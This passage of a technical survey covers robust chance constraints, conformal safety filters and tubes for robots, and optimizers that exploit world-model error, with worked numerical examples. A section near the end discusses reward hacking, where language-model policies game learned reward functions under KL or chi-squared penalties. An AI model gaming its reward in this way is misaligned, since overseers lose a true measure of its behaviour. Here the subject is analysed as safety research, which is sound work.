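Such sets grow because each step starts with the error left by the previous ones. For a drone, *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) bounds the next error by L times the current one, plus the new disturbance. Suppose each new disturbance is at most 0.1. If L = 1.1, the error can reach 5.7 after 20 steps. If a controller corrects deviations well enough to reduce L to 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.5.

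*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that see only camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns. A second network predicts the next latent state. The paper's planner, SLS², chooses a path and a feedback controller together. It also computes a tube around the path that contains every latent state the robot could reach if the prediction errors stay within their limits, and it requires the entire tube to be safe.

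The error limits come from conformal calibration. Nath and colleagues divide the total miss rate δ equally among the T steps of a path, so each step has a miss rate of δ/T. By Bonferroni's inequality, all the errors are then within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 steps and a total miss rate of 5%, the rate per step is 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration examples.

The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the errors on the planned path are exchangeable with the calibration errors, even though the planner chooses where the robot goes. To make this assumption more plausible, Nath and colleagues collect calibration data from varied, randomized runs and keep the tube inside the region those data cover. The theorem also assumes that the controller is robust in a linear approximation of the learned model,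 and that the error limits computed along the planned path are wide enough for the states the robot actually visits.

Even then, the tube's safety depends on how accurately a network classifies latent states as harmful. Nath and colleagues calibrate this network separately on images of violations, and the tube theorem doesn't account for the network's errors.

### Worst-case predictions without a harm probability

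Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, also work with latent states, but their model predicts a distribution over the next one. Their method, LUCID, places a KL ball around this distribution. Distributions in this ball may include latent states that represent something physically impossible, so LUCID also excludes states that look too different from the training data. In one of their examples, the adversary can choose latent states in which a block falls in an impossible way if these states aren't excluded.

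LUCID has a worst-case recursion much like the one for robust Markov decision processes, with a new disturbance at every state and action. However, it computes a safety score instead of a harm probability. A learned margin ℓ(z) is positive if the latent state z is safe and negative if it is a failure, and

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of min over P in 𝒫(z, a) of E[V(z′)] }.

The filter permits an action if its score is positive, but a positive score doesn't make harm unlikely. Suppose that, in the worst case, the next state has a score of +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. The average is +0.2, so the filter permits the action even though it may fail 40% of the time.

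The conformal guarantee concerns only the size of the ball. Seo and Bajcsy record the largest divergence at any step of each calibration run, then choose a radius that covers, for example, 99% of new runs at every step. This avoids dividing the miss rate by the number of steps, but each run gives only one calibration example. With their 50 runs on a real robot arm, the smallest miss rate they can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%.

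No theorem extends this coverage guarantee to a bound on harm. LUCID trains one network to find bad disturbances and another to respond to them. Seo and Bajcsy warn that the disturbance network may miss the worst outcomes, and that the coverage guarantee may weaken as the disturbances move the predictions away from the calibration data.

They tested the radius on a simulated car subject to random pushes, for which they could compute the truly unsafe states.

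| Ambiguity set | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| KL radius halved | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| KL radius doubled | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Unfamiliar states not excluded | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Doubling the radius makes the filter nearly useless, and halving it makes the filter much less safe. The adversary can use the full radius at every step, so a small excess in each step's ambiguity set adds up along the path.

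### Failure rates in tests

The table compares three of the methods with less robust alternatives. Each pair of figures lists the alternative's result first.

| Method and task | Alternative | Failures or violations | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRS-gatekeeper, simulated vehicle | Earlier filter that ignores random noise | 84% → 4% | Time to goal 6.5 s → 7.5 s |
| DRS-gatekeeper, simulated racing car | No filter | 24% → 8% | Speed 52.5 → 51.6 m/s |
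| DRS-gatekeeper, simulated F-16 | No filter | 60% → 12% | Speed 200 → 194 m/s |
| SLS², moving a cube below a height limit | Same planner without the tube | 69% → 6% | Goal reached 86% → 97% |
| SLS², moving a rope around an obstacle | Same planner without the tube | 31% → 0% | Goal reached 92% → 89% |
| LUCID, sliding a block off another | Filter based on average predictions | 54% → 19% | Task completed 45% → 73% |

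The robust methods reduced failures in every row, often with little loss of performance. But the failure rates are far above the 1% cap in the vehicle example, and the tests are too small to verify a cap that low. For the rope, no violations in 35 trials rules out only violation rates above about 8%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in six simulated settings, including versions of Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples per action and state. It met the required safety level in all of them. With few samples, a shield built from point estimates earned high rewards but often failed to meet that level. With too little data, the ambiguity sets were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the cap. As data accumulated, rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. Each safety estimate came from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds,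 so even observing no violations would rule out only violation rates above about 6%.

The F-16 had a cap of 5%, yet 6 of 50 flights failed. If the true failure rate were 5%, six or more failures would occur only about 4% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the cap applied to each of the many certificates during a flight, not to the whole flight. Cherenson and colleagues also hadn't verified the backup policy for the F-16 or the racing car. They chose the F-16's backup policy, a climb out of the canyon, by hand, and they set the constant L to a fixed value. For a complicated machine, showing that the assumptions hold may be harder than proving the bound.

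On a real robot arm that served fried eggs from a spatula, LUCID's safety filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful recordings of the simulated block task under 20 different combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. With LUCID, 77 caused no failure under any combination, compared with 11 for a filter based on average predictions and 10 with no filter. The overall failure rate fell from 47% without a filter to 11% with LUCID, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 33% to 34%. In most of the runs where LUCID prevented a failure, the robot didn't finish the task.

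## How far the constraint restrains an optimizer that exploits model error

Under an ordinary chance constraint, a planner that compares more options is more likely to find one whose risk the model underestimates. The robust constraint avoids this problem if its ambiguity set contains the true distribution of outcomes for every option the planner can choose. That condition is hard to meet because a good optimizer often finds options that nobody has tried.

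### One guarantee for every decision

Let x be the decision that the planner returns, and let P_true be the true distribution of ξ when the vehicle carries out x. If P_true belongs to the ambiguity set 𝒫 and x satisfies the robust constraint, then

P_true(harm | x) ≤ sup { P(harm | x) : P in 𝒫 } ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because P_true is in the set, and the second because x satisfies the constraint. The proof doesn't involve the candidates that the planner rejected, so their number doesn't matter. Engineers who test decisions on simulated runs have to account for that number, and in the earlier example, allowing for 1,000 candidates raised the number of runs they needed from 12,000 to about 40,000.

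If the engineers build the ambiguity set from data with 95% confidence and the same true distribution applies to every decision, the 5% risk that the set excludes that distribution applies once for all plans, rather than separately for each. Weather is an example, because its distribution is the same whichever plan the planner picks.

In the earlier example with 20 routes, however, each route has its own standard deviation, which the engineers estimate with a typical error of 0.1. Suppose they add 0.16 to each estimate, so that each upper limit is right with 95% confidence. There is still a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 limits is too low. The true standard deviation is 1 for every route, so if any limit is too low, the lowest one is, and it belongs to the route the planner picks. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits at once, the engineers have to add 0.28. They therefore still have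 to correct for the number of candidates, but they do it when they build the sets.

### Maneuvers that the data don't cover

Suppose the planner finds a maneuver that the engineers have no records of, in which the vehicle swings past the obstacle without slowing down. The model still uses a standard deviation of 1 for the lateral error, but at this speed the true value is 3. The robust constraint requires the same clearance as for an ordinary pass, because the reference distribution and the radius are the same. The planner chooses the maneuver because it is faster.

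The table uses the clearances from the earlier sections, where each radius was just large enough to include a standard deviation of 1.3.

| Constraint | Clearance | Real collision probability in the new maneuver | Largest real standard deviation at which the clearance meets the 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance constraint | 2.33 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Chi-squared | 3.48 | 12% | 1.5 |
| KL | 4.76 | 5.6% | 2.0 |
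| Type-2 Wasserstein | 5.65 | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| Known mean and standard deviation | 12.93 | 0.0008% | 5.6 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein | 26.60 | Almost zero | 11.4 |

The KL ball cuts the collision probability by about three quarters but leaves it at more than five times the cap. The type-1 ball prevents nearly all collisions, although it doesn't contain the real distribution either. That distribution is at a type-1 distance of 1.6 from the model, and the ball's radius is 0.239. The vehicle is safe because the clearance happens to be far larger than the 6.98 it needs.

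A fixed radius therefore reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and exploitation increases as the search gets stronger. Suppose the model assigns every maneuver a standard deviation of 1, but the real value is above 2 for 1 maneuver in 10, above 3 for 1 in 100 and above 5 for 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that maneuvers with larger real standard deviations are faster. At the KL clearance of 4.76, most maneuvers meet the cap. A planner that picks the fastest of 100 maneuvers will typically choose one with a real standard deviation of about 3, which raises the collision probability to 5.6%. If it compares 10,000, the standard deviation is about 5 and the collision probability about 17%.

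Extra margin can even cause harm. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a system that responds to commands in the opposite direction from its model. If x is the distance from harm and u is the command, the distance changes at rate u in the model but at rate −(1 + x)u in reality. The calibration policy always gives the command −0.3, so the real distance grows and every calibration run is safe. The error bound that covers 90% of these runs is about 1.34. Near the boundary, a controller that uses this bound as its margin must give a command large enough to move the system away from harm in the model, even after an error of that size. In reality, that command moves the system toward harm, and the system becomes unsafe with probability 1.

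Without any margin, the same controller would have been safe, because it would never have given a positive command. A larger margin doesn't help, because at the boundary the command has to be at least as large as the margin, and the model's error is twice the command. The example is artificial, since anyone who looked at the calibration runs would notice that the system moved the wrong way. But it shows why an error bound measured under one policy may not hold under a policy optimized using that bound.

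### Sets that depend on the decision

The direct fix is to give each decision x its own ambiguity set 𝒫(x), as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) does for several common types of set. The two-line proof still works if 𝒫(x) contains the true distribution under x for every x the planner can choose. Robust Markov decision processes already use a separate set for each state and action.

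The engineers then have to know how decisions change the distribution. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) includes a test problem in which a seller sets prices and orders stock before demand is known. A formula gives the mean and standard deviation of demand at each price, and the ambiguity set allows for deviations from both. Compared with a set that ignores prices, this set reduced the seller's disappointment, the gap between expected and actual results, by up to 65%. The optimizer's decisions turned out better even though it forecast worse results. In a second problem, where customers' demand depends on where a company opens its facilities, costs on new data fell by up to 7%. These figures concern costs rather than a cap on harm, and the gains depend on having a reasonable formula for the effect of each decision.

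Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply the idea to a harm cap. A car must avoid a pedestrian, who reacts to the car. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and stays clear of a tube of radius r around it. Runs under the current policy show which radius q is large enough to contain the pedestrian's real path with 90% probability. Under a new policy, the pedestrian may behave differently, so the new radius must satisfy

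r ≥ q + β × (largest change in the car's control inputs),

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond.

This rule is circular, because the radius determines the policy and the policy determines the radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve it by assuming that a small change in the radius causes only a small change in the policy. The last term is then at most κ times the change in the radius, for some number κ. If the data support a smaller radius than the current one, r₀, the new radius is

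r = (q + κr₀)/(1 + κ).

A simulation with drones started with a radius of 8 meters and κ = 0.6. The first runs supported a radius of 1.31 meters, but the rule reduced the radius only to 3.82 meters, because a sudden change of policy could have made the other drones behave differently. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 meter.

The radius can always shrink in this way. But if the data require a larger radius and κ is 1 or more, no radius satisfies the rule, because each increase changes the policy enough to require an even larger one. The problem is worse for long plans because the bound on β grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 2026 paper on controllers uses the same fix, and its bound also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

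In the pedestrian simulation, the predictor was designed to ignore the pedestrian's reaction to the car. Under the rule, the radius settled at about 0.78, and the tube still contained the pedestrian's path at the target rate of 90%. Two methods that never updated their data used a radius of about 0.54, and their tubes contained almost none of the paths. A third method updated its data but did not account for the effect of the next policy change, and its tubes also contained almost none of the paths in the early rounds. These failures show that the guarantee no longer held. They don't show that the car hit anyone, because pedestrians in this simulation move away from the car, and a pedestrian outside the tube isn't necessarily in its way.

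In the drone simulation, no method caused any collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they made up for any mistakes in the margin. Both experiments compared ways of setting the margin and didn't vary how hard the planner searched, so we can't tell from them how much worse a stronger optimizer would do.

### Staying near the data

A new maneuver may have no records. The engineers can then let the ambiguity set grow with the distance from the nearest data. Suppose they have records for speeds up to 10, where the standard deviation is at most 1.3, and they assume it rises by at most 0.5 for each additional unit of speed. The standard deviation at speed 14 could then be as high as 3.3, so a maneuver at that speed requires a clearance of 7.68, which is enough for the real standard deviation of 3.

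This also changes which plan the planner chooses. If each unit of clearance adds a second and the maneuver saves two seconds, a planner with a fixed radius takes the maneuver. But if the familiar pass needs only 3.02 units of clearance and the maneuver needs 7.68, the extra clearance adds 4.66 seconds, more than the maneuver saves, so the planner takes the familiar pass.

The guarantee now depends on the assumed growth rate of 0.5. If the engineers had assumed 0.25, they would have allowed for a standard deviation of only 2.3. The required clearance would have been 5.35, and the real collision probability would have been 3.7%.

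Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use a growth rate of this kind to decide where an agent may explore. Their uncertain model lists every next state that could follow each state and action, without probabilities. The agent may take an action only if every listed next state is safe and leaves it with another permitted action. As it acts within this zone of permitted states and actions, it observes the true next states. If the next state can't change faster than some constant L as the state and action change, these observations also rule out some of the next states listed for states and actions outside the zone. The zone then grows, and the process repeats.

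Like the two-line proof, the guarantee assumes that the list contains the real next state for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. In one test, Yang and colleagues built the initial lists around the real next states, so this assumption held from the start, and the agent explored without a single violation. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if a list omitted the real next state.

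The result of the same test depended heavily on L, whose correct value was 1.73. With L = 1.90, an overestimate of 10%, the agent eventually explored the entire zone in which safe operation was possible. With L = 2.00, an overestimate of 16%, it explored only about 1% of the zone, which made it almost useless. Engineers usually don't know the correct value and have to choose a generous upper limit, because too low a value could remove the real next state from the list.

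### Harms that no radius covers

A larger ambiguity set adds distributions, but it doesn't change which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it is hard to specify a complex task without leaving a substantial gap between what people wrote down and what they meant. In the vehicle example, only collisions with the obstacle count as harm. Suppose a cycle lane begins at a distance of 4. At the ordinary clearance of 2.33, the vehicle stays out of the lane on nearly every pass. At the KL clearance of 4.76, it drives in the lane most of the time. The robust constraint reduces collisions with the obstacle but creates a harm that the specification omits, and a larger radius makes this worse.

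Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications. That helps if at least one of them includes the cyclists.

Missing variables have a similar effect. Suppose the world model has no variable for the cars behind the vehicle. Late braking saves time, and the rear-end collisions it causes don't appear under any distribution in the ball, which covers an effect only if it changes a recorded variable. The planner can exploit this omission without detecting it, because it only compares travel times, and a plan that shifts its risks onto something outside the model looks better than one that doesn't.

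### Evidence from learned world models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, call this problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the phrase to work from 2018 and 2019. The problem is especially serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't correct the model's errors by trying things out.

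Several well-known methods make the agent pessimistic about what the records don't cover. MOPO (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. MOReL (2020) adds dead ends to the model in those places, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) groups both with COMBO (2021) as methods that don't treat all of a model's predictions as equally reliable. RAMBO (2022) comes closer to the robust constraint because it trains the model as an adversary of the policy. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) proposes a successor to RAMBO called ROMI, which moves the model's predictions toward the worst states in a set of adjustable size.

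These methods protect the agent's reward but don't cap the probability of harm. The difference matters most for penalties, because a high enough predicted reward can outweigh a penalty but can't make up for violating a chance constraint.

Language model training often includes another kind of penalty. The model learns to score well under a reward function learned from human judgments, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. The KL divergence here limits how far the policy may move, not which distributions of the world the engineers consider. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this penalty works depends on how common large errors in the reward function are. If they are very rare (a light tail), weakening the penalty can make outcomes arbitrarily good. If they are more common (a heavy tail), some policies achieve arbitrarily high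 reward with outcomes no better than the original model's.

Suppose a policy moves 1% of its choices to a group of outputs that the original model produces with probability 10⁻¹². Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.22. If the probability of an error above t is 1/t², the outputs in this group can all have errors above one million. Such errors average two million, so the policy's average error rises by about 20,000. If the errors are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, no policy with the same KL divergence can raise the average by more than 0.66.

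Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with a light tail, but warn that future reward functions may have errors with heavier tails. A chi-squared penalty is much stricter about rare outputs, and the same 1% shift has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues apply such a penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that, under their definition of reward hacking, optimizing the flawed reward with this penalty improves the true reward. In their experiments, penalties on visits led to a higher true reward than penalties on the choice of actions alone. Both papers study rewards rather than harm caps.

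*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that if the agent can make arbitrary small changes to its action probabilities, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or unless the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

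Small mistakes in the ranking may not matter, so the paper also calculates a safe horizon, the longest planning horizon at which no ranking mistake can exceed a chosen size. Let δ be the model's largest error in total variation at any state and action, and let the reward for each step lie between 0 and 1. If the engineers tolerate mistakes worth up to one full step's reward, the safe horizon is

1 + 1/√δ.

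An error of 1% per step allows a horizon of 11 steps. For 101 steps, the error may be at most 0.01%.

This theorem doesn't contradict the two-line proof. The theorem applies even to a reward that only penalizes harm, so for some pair of policies, an imperfect model will misjudge which is safer. But the robust constraint doesn't need a correct ranking, only a worst-case harm probability at least as high as the true one.

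Exploitation of model error isn't always severe. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted rewards were close to actual rewards on a task where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. *Dream-MPC* suggests that this is because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. That explanation fits the idea of a safe horizon, though the measurement covers only one task and 30 test episodes.

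Other recent work tries to reduce the need for pessimism. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that excessive pessimism prevents an agent from using what it could safely infer about unfamiliar situations. They keep a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. *RENEW* (2026) proposes correcting the model using people's judgments of which predicted sequences are more realistic. People can often recognize a physically impossible prediction even if they couldn't demonstrate the right behavior. Their judgments could remove the crude errors that optimizers exploit, but not errors that look plausible.

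Fewer experiments involve a limit on harm. They include the pedestrian and drone simulations, the exploration tests by Yang and colleagues, and the tests of filters and shields in the previous section. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) also uses a robust form of conformal prediction to keep a safety guarantee when the environment differs from the training data, and reports safe plans under several kinds of simulated change. The evidence that robust methods limit harm therefore comes mostly from small simulated tasks, while the wider literature on exploitation shows mainly that pessimism protects rewards.

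### Using up the allowance

An optimizer will push the worst-case probability to exactly 1%, the most the constraint permits. But the actual probability reaches 1% only if the real distribution is as harmful for this decision as the worst one in the set.

The actual model error is often far less harmful than the worst case in the KL ball. At the KL clearance of 4.76, the collision probability is about 0.0001% if the model is right and about 0.012% if the real standard deviation is 1.3. It reaches 1% only under the ball's worst distribution, which makes collisions far more likely and changes almost nothing else, unlike the wider errors that occur in rain.

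With a tighter set, the optimizer can get closer to the allowed collision probability. Suppose the set contains only normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 1.3, so that every route requires a clearance of 3.02. The real collision probability is then between 0.13% and 1%, depending on the route. If the fastest routes also have the widest errors, the planner will choose one with a probability close to 1%, as would an optimizer that sought collisions. Neither can exceed 1% if the set is valid, but the engineers should choose a risk level that they would accept even if the planner reaches it. For repeated decisions, they also need a limit on the total risk over the whole run, or the planner can use the full allowance again at every step.

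The chance constraint doesn't limit how severe the harm is. A plan that scrapes the obstacle on 1% of passes and a plan that hits it at full speed on 1% of passes both satisfy the same constraint. If the second plan is faster, the planner will choose it. To limit severity, the engineers can set a much lower risk level for severe collisions, or use a CVaR constraint with a loss that grows with the speed of impact.

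## What the protection costs

A robust constraint makes the vehicle keep more distance than an accurate model would require, which adds time to every trip. The added time depends more on the risk level than on the shape of the ambiguity set.

### Very small risk levels

The table gives the clearances for a world model with standard deviation 1 when the real standard deviation is 1.3. Each set is just large enough to contain the real distribution. The third column uses a cap of 1 in 10,000, the level in Dalrymple's sample specification.

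| Ambiguity set | Clearance at ε = 0.01 | Clearance at ε = 0.0001 | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions only | 3.02 | 4.83 | Like √ln(1/ε) |
| Chi-squared | 3.48 | 5.44 | Like √ln(1/ε) |
| Type-4 Wasserstein | 3.83 | 7.89 | Like 1/ε^(1/4) |
| KL | 4.76 | 40.8 | Like 1/√ε |
| Type-2 Wasserstein | 5.65 | 34.0 | Like 1/√ε |
| Known mean and standard deviation, single peak | 8.57 | 86.7 | Like 1/√ε |
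| Known mean and standard deviation | 12.93 | 130 | Like 1/√ε |
| Type-1 Wasserstein | 26.60 | 2,398 | Like 1/ε |
| Total variation | None is enough | None is enough | |

Lowering the cap increases the clearance required under the real distribution by 60%. With the KL ball, the required clearance rises to almost nine times its previous value, and with the type-1 ball it rises to 90 times. If the model's standard deviation is 10 centimeters, the vehicle needs 48 centimeters of clearance under the real distribution, while the type-1 ball requires 240 meters.

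The adversary only has to raise the harm probability above ε, so when ε is small it needs to corrupt very few passes and can move each one further. The type-1 radius of 0.239 allows a move of 24 on 1% of passes, or 2,394 on one pass in 10,000. In the KL ball, the adversary can also make a rare harm vastly more likely, whereas the chi-squared ball limits the increase in its probability to a factor of about 3,800 at the lower cap.

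The type-4 row is new and, like the type-2 row, follows from the constraint by Hota and colleagues. The type-4 radius that contains the real distribution is 0.39, which is larger than the type-1 radius, but the clearance grows only with the fourth root of 1/ε, so the lower cap requires much less extra clearance.

More data can shrink a radius, but not easily by this much. Suppose the engineers accept a clearance of 9.67, twice what the vehicle needs at the lower cap. The type-1 radius can then be at most 0.00057. The engineers would need about 12 million passes just to keep chance error in the recorded average within that radius in at least 95% of data sets. Even with that much data, an allowance of 0.239 for wet roads would be about 400 times the largest acceptable radius.

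### Measured trade-offs

The vehicle example exaggerates the cost in one respect, because the radius covers a large structural error. Xie measured the cost of covering statistical error alone. In the test, a planner with 100 records chooses what proportion of each of 20 items to pack. Each item has a different random weight under each of 10 capacity limits. The planner tries to maximize the value of the packed items while satisfying all 10 limits with at least 95% probability.

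Xie tried type-1 radii from 0.01 to 0.1, estimated how often each plan broke a limit on 10,000 fresh samples, and repeated the estimate 10 times. Xie then chose the smallest radius at which the 90th percentile of these estimates was at most 5%. The table groups the 11 test problems by that radius, and its last column shows the loss in value compared with an ordinary chance constraint.

| Chosen radius | Problems | Violation, ordinary constraint | Violation, robust constraint | Value given up |
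|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 8.0–9.6% | 3.9–4.7% | 2.4–2.6% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 8.7–12.1% | 2.8–4.4% | 3.6–5.0% |
| 0.03 | 5 | 11.8–15.3% | 3.1–4.7% | 5.0–7.2% |

The ordinary plans broke a limit in at most 5 of their own 100 records, but in 8% to 15% of fresh samples. This is the optimizer's curse. Removing it lowered the value by about 5% on average, which seems reasonable for cutting violations by more than half.

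The result is limited evidence for the method. Violations are below 5% because Xie chose the radius to keep them there, using the same test samples that the table reports. The 10 repetitions also seem to redraw only the test samples, not the 100 records, so the figures describe 11 particular plans. Xie didn't compare the robust constraint with an ordinary one at a stricter risk level, which might have reduced violations at a similar cost.

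Another of Xie's tests shows how the radius and the risk level interact. Here the planner has 1,000 records and must either pack each item whole or leave it out. These are the average values of the best plans over the same 10 problems.

| Risk level | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| 5% | 88.7 | 85.4 |

At a 10% risk level, doubling the radius didn't lower the plan's value in any of the 10 problems, but at 5% it lowered the value by almost 4%. A plan can't include part of an item, so its value changes in steps and falls only when a larger radius forces the planner to give up or exchange an item.

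At a large enough radius, no plan may be left at all, as in the shipping problem of Chen and colleagues.

### When caution saves money

In Xie's tests, protection could never raise the value, because breaking a capacity limit carried no penalty. If harm is penalized, a moderate radius can improve both safety and performance. Suppose each unit of clearance takes a second and a collision counts as a 1,000-second delay. With the real standard deviation of 1.3, the average total delay per pass is as follows.

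| Clearance | Source | Average cost in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | Ordinary chance constraint | 39.1 |
| 3.02 | Real distribution | 13.0 |
| 4.76 | KL | 4.9 |
| 12.93 | Known mean and standard deviation | 12.9 |
| 26.60 | Type-1 Wasserstein | 26.6 |

The lowest possible loss is 4.8 seconds, at a clearance of 4.4. The KL ball comes close to this by luck, since its construction doesn't take the collision penalty into account. Even the type-1 clearance does better than the ordinary constraint here, though it would be by far the worst choice in the table if the collision penalty were 100 seconds.

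Something similar may have happened in Jiang and Guan's portfolio test, where the KL portfolios outperformed the benchmark.

### Cheaper sets and what they assume

Engineers can reduce the extra clearance by excluding distributions they consider impossible. A limit on the size of the error helps most. If the error can't exceed 6, any clearance above 6 satisfies the constraint for every set in the first table, including total variation. At a cap of 0.01%, a clearance of 6 is only 24% more than the real distribution requires.

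The whole guarantee then depends on the error limit. If the error exceeds this limit on more than one pass in 10,000, the vehicle may break the cap. To confirm the limit at 95% confidence, the engineers need about 30,000 passes with no error above it, all in the conditions where they will use the vehicle.

Assumptions about the distribution's shape don't keep the clearance small when the cap is very small. Even if the engineers know that the distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, the clearance grows like 1/√ε as the cap ε shrinks, and reaches 61.3 at a cap of 0.01%.

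A higher Wasserstein type changes the growth rate, as the type-4 row shows, but requires the engineers to exclude rare, very large errors. The vehicle in the earlier example slides 1,000 units once in 100,000 passes, and these errors alone make the type-4 distance about 56. A type-4 ball large enough to include them would require a clearance of more than 560 at the lower cap. The engineers would do better to count the slides separately, since the slides use only a tenth of that cap.

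For rare events, engineers can also model the tail of the distribution on its own. Extreme value theory gives a standard form for this. Above a high threshold, the excess y of many common distributions approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + κy/s)^(−1/κ).

Here s is a scale and κ describes how heavy the tail is. At κ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/s). Suppose 1% of the errors exceed 3 and s = 0.4. For a cap of 0.01%, the clearance is 4.8 if κ = 0, 6.0 if κ = 0.2 and 10.2 if κ = 0.5.

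With 5,000 passes, the engineers have only about 50 errors above 3, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.28 in κ at 95% confidence. If their best estimate is 0, they can include all values up to 0.28 in the ambiguity set, which gives a clearance of 6.8. That is far less than the KL ball requires, but it depends on the tail keeping the same form beyond the largest recorded error. If the records contain no skids on ice, the errors during a skid could have a completely different tail.

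### Letting the permitted harm rise with distance

With an ambiguity set, the cap applies in full to a distribution just inside the boundary and not at all to one just outside. Globalized robustness instead applies the full cap within a core set, and outside it the permitted harm rises with distance from the core.

For the vehicle, the engineers might require a collision probability of at most 1% for standard deviations up to 1.1 and allow one more percentage point for each additional 0.2, so the limit would be 5.5% at a standard deviation of 2. A clearance of 3.20 meets these limits for all standard deviations up to 2, while keeping the limit at 1% over the same range requires a clearance of 4.65.

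Robust satisficing goes further and has no core set. The engineers fix an acceptable level of performance and look for the decision whose results worsen most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the reference. Long and co-workers proposed it in 2023 to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case methods, according to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026). Applied to a harm cap with type-1 distances, the requirement is

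P(harm | x) ≤ ε + k · W₁(P, P₀) for every distribution P,

where P₀ is the reference distribution. The planner makes k as small as the time or money available allows.

With recorded data, this is easy to check. In the duality bound for Wasserstein balls, replace the price λ with k. The requirement then holds exactly when

(1/N) Σ max(1 − k dᵢ, 0) ≤ ε,

where dᵢ is again the distance from record i to harm. In the earlier example with 100 records, the left-hand side is 2% at k = 1. The harm probability is therefore at most 2% plus the distance, for every distribution. At a distance of 0.03 the bound is 5%, which matches the worst case found earlier, and at 0.1 it is 12%.

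This kind of bound holds however wrong the model is, but it doesn't make strong protection cheaper. To keep the extra probability of harm at distance θ to at most ε, the engineers need k ≤ ε/θ. Any record closer to harm than θ/ε then adds to the sum, and this is the same long distance that made type-1 balls so expensive. Robust satisficing saves money only if the engineers accept a higher probability of harm when the model is badly wrong. Someone who has set a cap of 1 in 10,000 for a serious accident may not accept 5% when the weather differs from the records.

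Engineers can also fix the schedule and find the most protection it allows. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2021) splits the robust constraint into two parts: the ordinary chance constraint must hold under the reference distribution, and the transport budget needed to break it must exceed the radius. Engineers can then maximize that budget. If the schedule allows a clearance of 5 and the cap is 1%, the worst 1% of the model's errors leave an average distance of about 2.3 to the obstacle. The budget is therefore 1% of 2.3, or 0.023, about a tenth of what wet roads would require.

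The evidence for robust satisficing is encouraging but indirect. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that robust satisficing solutions dominated those of ordinary robust optimization in numerical tests by Long and co-workers. It also reports that Sim and co-workers found satisficing generally better on well-known prediction data sets when they chose both methods' settings by cross-validation. Sim helped develop the method. These tests also concern performance targets, not caps on the probability of harm.

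The theory is also incomplete. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* discusses a 2024 result in which the error bound grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new environments. The paper objects that accepting a worse performance target for the sake of robustness only loosens this bound and provides no certified gain in robustness.

Another objection is that the satisficing solution may not be the best worst-case choice at any radius. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs cases where this happens. A simplified version with three plans shows how.

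| Plan | Worst-case harm at distance 0 | At distance 1 | At distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| C | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

If harm rises linearly between these points, at least one of A and B is safer than C at every distance. But with a limit of 0.75% at distance 0, satisficing rules out B and then selects C over A because C's harm rises more slowly. This may be reasonable, since C is safer than A when the model is badly wrong. But engineers with a fair idea of the distance could do better by using that estimate.

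### Systems that people switch off

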